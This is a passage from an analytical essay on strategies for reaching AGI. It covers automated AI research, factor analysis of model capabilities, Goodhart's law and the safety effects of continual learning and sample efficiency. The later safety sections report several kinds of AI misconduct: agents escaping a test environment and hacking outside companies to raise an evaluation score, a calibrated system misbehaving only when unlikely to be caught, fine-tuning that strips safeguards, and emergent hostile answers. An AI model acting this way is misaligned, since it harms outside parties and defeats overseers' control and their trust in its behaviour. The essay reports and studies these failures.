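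This argument is circular when applied to the missing parts of AGI. If AGI has to be able to learn after release, somebody must solve that problem before there is an AGI to work on it. The argument works only for problems that AGI doesn't depend on, such as designing a cheaper battery.

The version that now guides much of the industry avoids the circle by asking for less than AGI. It runs as follows:

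1. Present methods can produce a system that is good at AI research, even if it lacks some of what AGI needs.
2. Many copies of that system would make AI research much faster.
3. Faster research would then find the missing capabilities sooner than people would by working on them now.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* disputes the first step. He finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning ability will discover how to build that ability, which people have been trying to do for most of a century. He also thinks the companies' behaviour shows that they don't expect to automate research soon. A system for AI research doesn't need to know how to make a consultant's slides, yet developers pay heavily to teach models such skills. This point is weaker, because a company that expects to automate research in two years still needs customers in the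 meantime.

A reader's comment below the essay gives a good reply to the first point. The automated researchers would only have to speed up the ordinary process of writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, which wouldn't take a flash of insight. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the present pace, research at five times that pace would get there in 1 to 3 years. The reader adds that thousands of copies could gather practice data together, so the group might learn a new job faster than a person even if each copy learns slowly. The reader makes an exception for skills like winning a war, which the copies couldn't practise thousands of times in parallel.

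The argument then depends on how large the speed-up is, and on whether it lasts.

### What the developers have measured

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. It says that people still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

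Anthropic, using a different measure, reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes both this figure and the company's massive internal spending on computation to speed up AI research.

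A large share of the work doesn't translate into an equally large gain in speed. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Suppose, for illustration, that the 26% is a share of working time and that Claude does that work ten times as fast as people would.

1 ÷ (0.74 + 0.026) ≈ 1.3

Even if Claude did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger because Claude presumably helps with much of the work it doesn't lead. But to reach the fivefold speed-up in the reader's comment, AI would have to take over tasks that account for at least 80% of the time, including time spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

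Measurements of the overall pace have changed quickly. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November an independent monitoring group concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the rate at which capabilities improve.

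The amendment is less definite than it sounds, because Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the model hasn't met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. The monitoring group's figure doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can double its pace by hiring people and buying processors, while the threshold is about progress that AI itself causes. Anthropic has also admitted that it didn't always recognise a significant acceleration promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

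### Whether the gains would build on themselves

Doubling the pace of research once would be useful, but supporters of this strategy usually hope for a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every new doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the one after that takes less than 7, so progress keeps accelerating. If every new doubling needs three times as much research, the next takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing a growing share of the work. The share of research that Claude leads could rise in either case.

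Research can get harder in ways that more automated engineers won't fix, for instance if experiments need more processors than a company can buy. Good judgment about which experiments to run may also be scarce. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

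Two papers are a very small sample, and the models were older than Astra. The authors may also have judged harshly, since they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, unlike the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, this test used outside judges and covered whole research projects. It suggests that in mid-2026 agents could do the engineering in a research project more reliably than they could produce findings experts would accept. If so, automated research should first speed up work on problems that already have clear tests, such as continual learning.

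### An intermediate target with a great deal of money behind it

Automated AI research is itself an intermediate target, since developers pursue it as a route to AGI and can measure it separately, for example by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Unlike continual learning or calibration, it is mainly a tool for building AGI. None of the four catalogues compared earlier lists it as a missing part of general intelligence.

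It is probably also the best-funded intermediate target, although companies don't publish separate budgets for it. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. He says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Serving customers will use a good part of that, but even a small fraction would be far more than the $110 million Noeri raised for self-improving systems.

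Some of this work would happen under direct pursuit anyway, because a better general model is usually also a better researcher. The two approaches differ when a laboratory has to choose between, say, practice tasks in AI research and in accountancy. A laboratory that picks AI research because it wants an automated researcher is targeting a specific capability.

The laboratory in the running example must then choose between working on learning after release directly and building an automated researcher first. The faster route depends on how long the problem would take at the present pace and how much the automated researcher would speed up the work. Suppose the staff would need six years to solve learning after release at their present pace. If they first spend two years building an automated researcher that doubles their speed, they finish in 2 + 6 ÷ 2 = 5 years, a year earlier. If it speeds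 them up by a factor of only 1.3, they finish in about 6.6 years, later than if they had started on the problem at once. They break even at a factor of 1.5. If the problem would take them only three years, the automated researcher would have to triple their speed just to break even.

So the strategy suits distant problems better than near ones, and estimates of how long continual learning will take range from a year or two to most of a decade. A smaller laboratory may not have to choose, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. It could start working on continual learning now and use other companies' research agents as they improve, unless those companies keep the best ones for themselves.

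## Objections to working on capabilities one at a time

A laboratory that starts work now on models that learn after release, and leaves the other missing capabilities to its general models, assumes that such learning is a separate problem and that it can recognise a solution. Critics have reasons to doubt both assumptions. The missing capabilities might all depend on one underlying ability, or be of little use until somebody combines them. A solution might also fail to bring AGI closer, or pass the test without providing the capability.

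### Whether capabilities share a cause

If one ability determines how well a model does at everything, a laboratory should improve that ability rather than work separately on each capability it affects. Researchers look for such an ability with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between test scores using a smaller number of hidden variables, called factors.

Suppose a few dozen models take tests of arithmetic, coding and reading, and their scores correlate as follows, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation:

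- arithmetic and coding: 0.72
- arithmetic and reading: 0.63
- coding and reading: 0.56

One factor can account for all three numbers. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for arithmetic, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading fit exactly (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for example). The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance, or spread of scores, that the factor explains. The average share is:

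(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.65, or 65%

Three tests are too few to check for a single common factor, because one factor will fit most sets of three positive correlations. Ten tests give 45 correlations to fit with only ten loadings, so a good fit is much stronger evidence.

Language models' scores show this pattern strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks using principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. One component explained 90% of the variance, whereas the general factor in human test scores typically explains 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities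 in large language models* (2023), the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests, but a second, weaker factor was also needed. Krakauer gives the sample size for that study as 591 models.

Other studies divide the scores differently. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. The three factors explained 82% of the variance, but the statistical model fitted the data poorly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) needed three components to explain about 97% of the variance across 77 models from 21 families. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to researchers applying factor analysis without meeting its conditions. One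 condition is that the tests cover most aspects of intelligence, and psychologists took decades to achieve that coverage for people.

Time also inflates the correlations. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that covers several years will show a general factor even if the skills are unrelated. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

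He also claims that models gain some skills at the expense of others. After subtracting the general component, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of this is probably an arithmetic result of the subtraction. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores have to add up to roughly zero. Five sets of scores with that constraint have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not models trade one skill for another.

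*DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, has better evidence that a model can be strong in one area without being strong in others. On its language-understanding benchmarks, which model was tested accounted for 67% of the variance in scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on another. On reasoning benchmarks, models' overall levels typically differed by about 6 points, but a model's result on a particular benchmark typically differed from its own overall level by about 12 points.

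Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart's objection to g applies here too, because a general factor needn't come from a single mechanism. Suppose several laboratories have separate teams for arithmetic, coding and reading, and the teams share nothing. The richest laboratory can afford the best team for each, so its models lead on all three tests. Factor analysis would find a general factor, but it would reflect differences in the laboratories' funding.

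Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and do so because customers want them all. Epoch AI says that benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. In its data, the main component explains about half the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern matches what Anthropic has chosen to work on, so Epoch AI considers it slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised practice tasks stronger evidence.

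An experiment would be more informative than another correlation. A laboratory could train a model on one skill and see whether the others improve.

The factor studies provide very little evidence about learning after release. None of the 27 tasks in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, and none of Krakauer's five core benchmarks, tests whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. Adding such a test might not help yet, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term storage, and a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything.

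### Whether capabilities work only together

Ben Goertzel argues that general intelligence depends on several mental processes helping each other, which he calls cognitive synergy. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) describes a hypothetical system that needs ten components to reach human level. With eight of them, it would be badly impaired, and with six or seven it might do hardly anything.

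Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger assumption, that for any single task somebody can write a simple special-purpose program that beats the six-component system. If so, every test of partial progress favours special-purpose programs over systems closer to AGI. One of their examples is Wozniak's coffee test. Some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass it, and others expect a purpose-built program could. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that people building an AGI needn't worry much about impressive intermediate results.

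*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) defines synergy more exactly. A process is "stuck" when it finds no step likely to bring the system closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one is stuck, so the other can help.

Suppose the accountants' model has one process that recalls old claims and another that reasons from the tax rules, and each gets stuck on 40% of claims. If they get stuck on the same claims, the model can't code 40% of them. If they get stuck independently, both get stuck on 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they never get stuck together, the model can code everything, provided one can always use what the other has done. Tests of each process alone would give identical results in all three cases. Goertzel conjectures that processes work best together when they are similar enough to translate each other's partial results but different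 enough to fail at different times. He hasn't proved this, but it is a good reason to test a new memory component together with the model that will use it.

The ten-component version of the argument is harder to believe now than it was in 2011. Present models lack lasting memory, which may be one of the critical components, yet they are useful for a wide range of work. General models also beat the purpose-built program at working out what pronouns refer to, the opposite of what Goertzel and Wigmore's stronger assumption predicts.

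Brain injuries are also evidence that a person can lose one important capability without losing the rest of their intelligence. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, known as H.M., who could no longer form lasting new memories after surgery for epilepsy. He couldn't live independently, but his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation.

A team with a bad design can also use synergy as an excuse. It can always blame its poor results on missing components, and nobody can check that claim until the design is complete.

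*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives a related account that researchers could test sooner. It describes general intelligence as a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working when something goes wrong. For example, a person whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by directing attention more carefully or relying on long-term knowledge. Some abilities support many others, and researchers could identify them by weakening one ability at a time and measuring how much the others decline.

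This experiment would help a laboratory choose an intermediate target by showing which ability's loss does the most damage elsewhere. No such experiment exists yet, so Reynolds suggests using weights from research on human intelligence in the meantime. His illustrative weights fit his argument badly. He objects that an equal-weight score understates how serious it is for a system to retain nothing, but he gives long-term storage a weight of 7%, less than the 10% it has in Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

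He would also retest systems after delays or without their usual aids, to see whether their pattern of strengths stays the same. He proposes measuring this with a correlation, but a system whose ten scores all fell by half would still get a perfect correlation. A laboratory would therefore also have to report the scores themselves.

### Steps that may lead nowhere

A laboratory could build a model that remembers every client's expense codes without bringing AGI any closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, warned against what he called the first-step fallacy, the belief that researchers have been moving along a continuum towards AI since their earliest programs, so any improvement counts as progress. His paper *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) repeats his brother Stuart's joke that this is like claiming a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards reaching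 the moon.

The first of four fallacies that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She notes that people greeted Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general AI, but that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle. Later models have done much better on tests of common sense, though that doesn't show that Deep Blue was a step towards them.

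Some narrow work has turned out to be a step towards more general systems, though the joke about the monkey is fair. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio developed attention, a method that helped a translation program identify which words of the original sentence mattered for the next word of the translation. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer around attention, again for translation, and it became the usual design for language models.

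Nobody could have been sure of this in 2014, but researchers can at least ask whether their solution would be useful outside the original task. A training rule that adds new skills without erasing old ones would probably be useful elsewhere, even if they had tested it only on accountancy, but a table of clients' expense codes would not.

Direct pursuit is open to the same objection, because a laboratory that trains a larger model assumes that it is moving along the continuum towards general intelligence. Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that nobody can score individual steps towards that goal, because there is no quantitative way to estimate how close a system is. If he is right, the problem is worse for direct pursuit, since a team working on memory can at least test whether its model remembers.

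### Meeting a target without gaining the capability

That advantage disappears if the model can pass the memory test without having a good memory. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Niven and Kao documented a clear case in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). In the benchmark they studied, a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim might be that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right answer is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

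BERT, Google's 2018 language model, got up to 77% of the questions right after training on the task. Untrained people averaged about 80%. But BERT got up to 71% when Niven and Kao showed it only the two possible answers, without the claim or the reason. It had learned that certain words, such as "not", appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Niven and Kao then added a reversed copy of every question, in which the opposite claim made the other answer correct, so these words no longer predicted the right answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, about the same as guessing.

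Roitblat generalises from such cases, arguing that a score shows that a system solved a problem but not how, so inferring a general method from success is a logical fallacy. One of his examples is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. One program might try every arrangement and find that none works. Another might reach the same answer by using the fact that a domino always covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners were both the same colour.

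Both programs pass the test, and Roitblat is right that this one result can't distinguish them. Testing them on a much larger board would, because the first program would never finish and the second would answer immediately. Niven and Kao's reversed questions worked the same way. A high score is never proof of a capability, but it is better evidence after somebody has tried hard to think of shortcuts and ruled them out.

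Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, proposed a different safeguard in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay. He would be interested in a coffee-making system only if it could show a history of learning its skills. Goertzel replied that a developer could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. Learning after release is harder to fake, because the examiner can invent expense codes on the day of the test.

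A laboratory pursuing AGI directly is less exposed to Goodhart's law than a team that relies on a single test, because it judges its models by many benchmarks, and a trick that works on one usually fails on others.

### When aiming at the goal is the problem

Another objection is that aiming for a goal can make it harder to reach, as Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) suggests. They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze, repeatedly copying some of the networks with random changes. One version of the program copied the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, copied those whose robots finished somewhere new, regardless of where the exit was.

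The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the exit, while the real route led away from it at first. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, while aiming for the exit solved it in only 3. Choosing networks at random did about as well, with 4. Both methods solved an easier maze, but novelty search needed only about a third as many trials.

The robots that aimed for the maze's exit got stuck because being close to it was a bad guide to whether they were on the right route. Direct pursuit has the same weakness if the systems that look most like AGI are in a dead end, which is roughly what Sutton thinks about language models. Intermediate targets would help if researchers knew which capabilities lead to AGI, as somebody with a map of the maze would know which turnings lead to the exit. Without that knowledge, the targets they choose may be in dead ends too.

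Lehman and Stanley designed their maze to be deceptive, though, and nobody knows how deceptive AI research is. The maze was also small. When they removed part of its outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the search for the exit in 2. There are endless untried ways to build an AI system, most of them useless, so research probably resembles the maze with part of its wall missing. The experiments are a good reason for a field or a large laboratory to fund some work that doesn't seem to lead towards AGI, but a weaker reason for a small laboratory to give up having a target.

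### Assembling parts or letting a search produce them

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune says most researchers follow what he calls the manual path to AI, in which they first discover the building blocks of intelligence and then put them together. He thinks that hardly anyone is working on the second phase and that it will be extremely hard. With 30 building blocks, for instance, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three could interact in unexpected ways.

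Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would search for a general intelligence and leave researchers to design only the search. It would have to learn the structure of the network, the learning rule, and the environments in which the system trains. Evolution shows that a search of this kind can succeed, since it produced human brains without a list of parts. The proposal also fits *The Bitter Lesson*, because it replaces human design with computation.

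A 2019 experiment by Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley shows on a small scale how a skill that nobody chose as an intermediate target might help a system learn another. Their program, POET, invented obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them, and it sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. POET solved courses that could not be solved by training on them alone from the start.

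The main difficulty with Clune's plan is the amount of computation it could need. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and Clune relies on researchers to find a search that needs far less. He doesn't claim to know which approach will produce AGI first and thinks people should pursue both. His plan also brings back some of the intermediate targets it was meant to avoid, because learning the structure, the learning rule and the environments are three separate research problems, and a laboratory could work on just one of them.

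### An illustration: how much time targeted work saves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI needs four capabilities that would take 2, 3, 5 and 9 years, with separate teams working on all of them at once. There is a 60% chance that general progress will solve the slowest one as a by-product after 3 years. If it does, AGI will take 5 years, because the five-year capability will finish last. Otherwise, AGI will take 9 years.

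expected finish = (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 9) = 6.6 years

If the laboratory puts extra people on the slowest capability and cuts it from 9 years to 6, the expected finish becomes:

(0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 6) = 5.4 years

The extra work takes 3 years off the slowest capability but only 1.2 years off the expected finish, because there is a 60% chance that nobody will need that capability.

| Change | Expected finish | Years saved |
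|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | 0 |
| Slowest capability cut from 9 years to 6 | 5.4 years | 1.2 |
| Five-year capability cut to 4 years | 6.0 years | 0.6 |
| Two-year and three-year capabilities halved | 6.6 years | 0 |
| All four cut by a third | 4.4 years | 2.2 |

Speeding up the two quickest capabilities saves no time, because they never finish last. Cutting the five-year capability by one year saves less than cutting the slowest by three, but it saves more per year cut. Each year off the five-year capability saves 0.6 years on average, until it is down to 3 years, while each year off the slowest saves 0.4. If a year's cut costs the same for either, the laboratory should work on the slowest capability only if the chance of a by-product solution is below 50%.

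If the four capability gaps shared a cause, that would favour general work. A single improvement might then cut all four times by a third, which would save 2.2 years. A shared cause would probably also make it more likely that other work would solve the slowest capability as a by-product. If that chance rose from 60% to 90%, the expected time to finish would be 5.4 years without any targeted work, and cutting the slowest capability from 9 years to 6 would save only 0.3 years.

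The effect of synergy depends on how the capabilities are connected. Suppose the last four years of work on the slowest capability can't begin until the five-year one is finished. Cutting the five-year capability to 4 years would then bring the other forward as well, from 9 years to 8:

(0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 8) = 5.6 years

That saves a full year, compared with 0.6 years when the two were independent. If the capabilities are useless until all four are in place, as in Goertzel and Wigmore's example, the expected finish date stays the same, but the laboratory might have nothing to sell and no convincing test results until the last one is finished.

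## Safety and the order in which capabilities arrive

Reaching AGI a year earlier is a benefit only if it is good for AGI to arrive sooner. Most respondents to the AAAI's survey prioritised an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over AGI itself. For people with that priority, the order in which capabilities arrive may matter more than when AGI arrives. Suppose the accountants' model will eventually be able to flag its own likely mistakes and learn from what users tell it. If flagging comes first, the firm can use it to catch errors the model learns from users, but if learning comes first, the model may pick up errors for a year without anyone noticing.

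### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The idea appeals to people who doubt that anyone can prevent a useful invention forever, because it may still be possible to delay the invention until a defence exists.

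*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. It starts from climate policy, which favours low-emission technologies as safer substitutes for older ones. A funder could similarly support software that finds security holes before supporting AI agents that can exploit them. The principle works only if people can predict a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. Prediction is particularly hard for basic AI research, because a method such as attention can end up being used for something very different from its original purpose.

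### A test for individual projects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests that a laboratory judge each project by whether it improves safety relative to general capability or simply advances both. More capable models often do better on safety tests even when no one has worked on safety, so a higher safety score alone is weak evidence of a relative improvement.

Suppose that, across past models, each 10-point rise in general accuracy came with a 5-point rise in a safety score for detecting unusual inputs. A new training method raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and the safety score from 60 to 65. That is the score expected at 80% accuracy, so the method hasn't improved safety relative to accuracy. Another method also raises the safety score to 65 but leaves accuracy at 70%, so its score is 5 points higher than expected. The calculation works like effective robustness.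 Hendrycks and Mazeika call the first method's accuracy gain a capabilities externality, and advise safety researchers to avoid such gains where they can. Their data on image networks show that some methods improve the detection of unusual inputs without making the network much more accurate.

The result of the test depends on which measures of general capability the laboratory uses. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest rewards in Atari games and accuracy on a standard set of images, neither of which requires a system to remember anything from a week earlier. A laboratory could enable its model to keep learning after release, see no change in these scores, and wrongly conclude that the work had no effect on general capability.

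Some researchers argue that they need more capable systems to study safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require them, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives the argument some support. He says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine for alignment research. If he is right, the argument was much stronger in 2023 than it is now.

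### When a model reports its doubts

Calibration is the clearest example of a target that improves safety without advancing general capability much. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty because improving accuracy clearly advances general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on many safety benchmarks with the general capability of dozens of language models. Calibration error was largely unrelated to capability, but the Brier score was closely related to it because that score also rewards accuracy. A laboratory that wants to improve safety should therefore report calibration error separately.

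Better calibration doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with advice from an AI system. When the system displayed its confidence, people adjusted their trust in its advice, but their predictions became no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people can correct the system's errors only if they have knowledge it lacks. The accountants are better placed because they can phone the client and ask who was at dinner.

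Calibration could also help a system deceive its overseers. If it can judge how likely it is to get caught, it can choose to misbehave only when the risk is low. This is an inference from what calibration is, and it would matter only for a system with aims its developers didn't intend. A dishonest system could also hide how confident it really is.

### When a released model keeps changing

Continual learning is harder to reconcile with present safety practice, because evaluators test a model before release and assume it will not change afterwards. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then followed harmful instructions it had previously refused. Even ordinary, harmless data weakened its safeguards somewhat. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user, and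 it began to give hostile answers on unrelated subjects, including that AI should enslave people.

These researchers chose the training data deliberately, so we are only inferring that everyday corrections from accountants would do similar damage. But testing would certainly become harder. If 1,000 firms each had a copy that updated every night, evaluators would face 365,000 versions a year.

Other evidence suggests that learning can also repair a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in models with the problem that Betley and colleagues had found. A model that keeps learning could receive such a correction within hours, whereas a flaw in a model with frozen weights stays in every copy until the next release. But somebody has to notice the problem first, which is a reason to develop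 calibration and monitoring before continual learning.

### When dangerous skills need less data

Sample efficiency has mixed effects on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a training method which made models more accurate and data-efficient also improved several measures of robustness and monitoring. A model that learns from fewer examples might also need fewer human judgments to learn what its developers want. But it could also learn a dangerous skill from fewer examples.

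Rules based on training computation would become less useful. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens is above that line:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25

If a better method reached the same skill with a tenth of the text, training would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. Hooker (2024) argues that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. That seems right as long as regulators keep lowering the threshold, though a lower threshold would also catch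 more harmless models.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) add that the largest developers benefit from better methods too. These developers would probably reach a dangerous capability first and could warn everyone else, giving society some time to prepare. How much time depends on how quickly the method spreads. In his November sequel, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power but proposes no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Capability thresholds would still work after a jump in sample efficiency. However, regulators can measure a capability only once it exists, whereas they can estimate computation before training starts.

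Removing dangerous text from training data would also protect less if models were more sample-efficient. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject with up to 300 million tokens. We can fairly safely infer that a more sample-efficient model would learn the same material from far fewer tokens.

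### Whether good behaviour generalises as well as skill

Better generalisation could keep a model behaving well in situations its developers never tested, which is why Hendrycks and Mazeika treat robustness to unusual events as a branch of safety research. But a model's skills may carry over to new situations when its intended goals don't.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system on a video game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the system was still skilled at avoiding obstacles but pursued the wrong goal, often running past the coin to the right-hand end. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued the same year that this failure will happen on a much larger scale as systems become more capable.

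Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues the opposite in a 2024 essay. He expects a system's values to extend to new situations more readily than its abilities, because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. Language models give his view some support, since they learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text. But the result with insecure code suggests that knowing those values doesn't guarantee acting on them. Neither side has tested its claim on systems much more capable than people. Until someone does, work on generalisation should count as advancing both safety and capability, and a laboratory should test what a model tries to do in new situations as well as what it can do.

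### Proposals to stop short of general agents

Some researchers think people could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without building general agents, which pursue goals through a series of their own actions. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the alternative "tool AI" and compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route but leaves the driving to the user.

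Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects general capability to come from many services, each with a limited task, including services that develop new services. AI research could then become almost fully automated without any single system improving itself in pursuit of its own goals. His model fits intermediate targets because developers can build and test each service separately. The services could still behave in unexpected ways when combined, even if each had been tested.

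*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a Scientist AI with two parts, one that forms theories to explain what it observes and another that uses them to answer questions. The system would have no goals of its own. It would attach a probability to every answer, so the design depends on those probabilities being well calibrated. The paper suggests using the system for scientific research and as a guardrail on other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

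The usual objection is that agents will outcompete tools in the market because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An accountant who takes 30 seconds to approve each of 500 suggested codes spends more than four hours on work that a rival firm with an agent would avoid. Branwen also thinks agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

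Events have supported him so far. Leading developers now build agents, despite some alarming failures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. But businesses accept slower procedures when the stakes are high enough. Many require two people to approve a large payment, even though this takes longer. Governments could require something similar for AI agents. Bengio's proposal also includes a guardrail designed for a world where other people build agents anyway.

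### The overhang argument

Holding back a capability may carry its own risk. The rest of the system can keep improving in the meantime, so adding the missing capability later may cause a sudden jump in what the system can do. Researchers call the unused potential an overhang.

Suppose all of an AI system's capabilities except lasting memory double in quality each year, from 1 now to 2 after one year and 16 after four. Suppose also that without memory, the system achieves half of what its other capabilities would allow. If memory arrives after one year, the system goes from 1 to 2. If it arrives after four years, the system goes from 8 to 16, and users and regulators would have to adjust to a step eight times as large.

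Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended that research in 2023 with an argument of this kind. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika count much of this work as advancing capability, since users prefer smarter models. Christiano replied that avoiding the research would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

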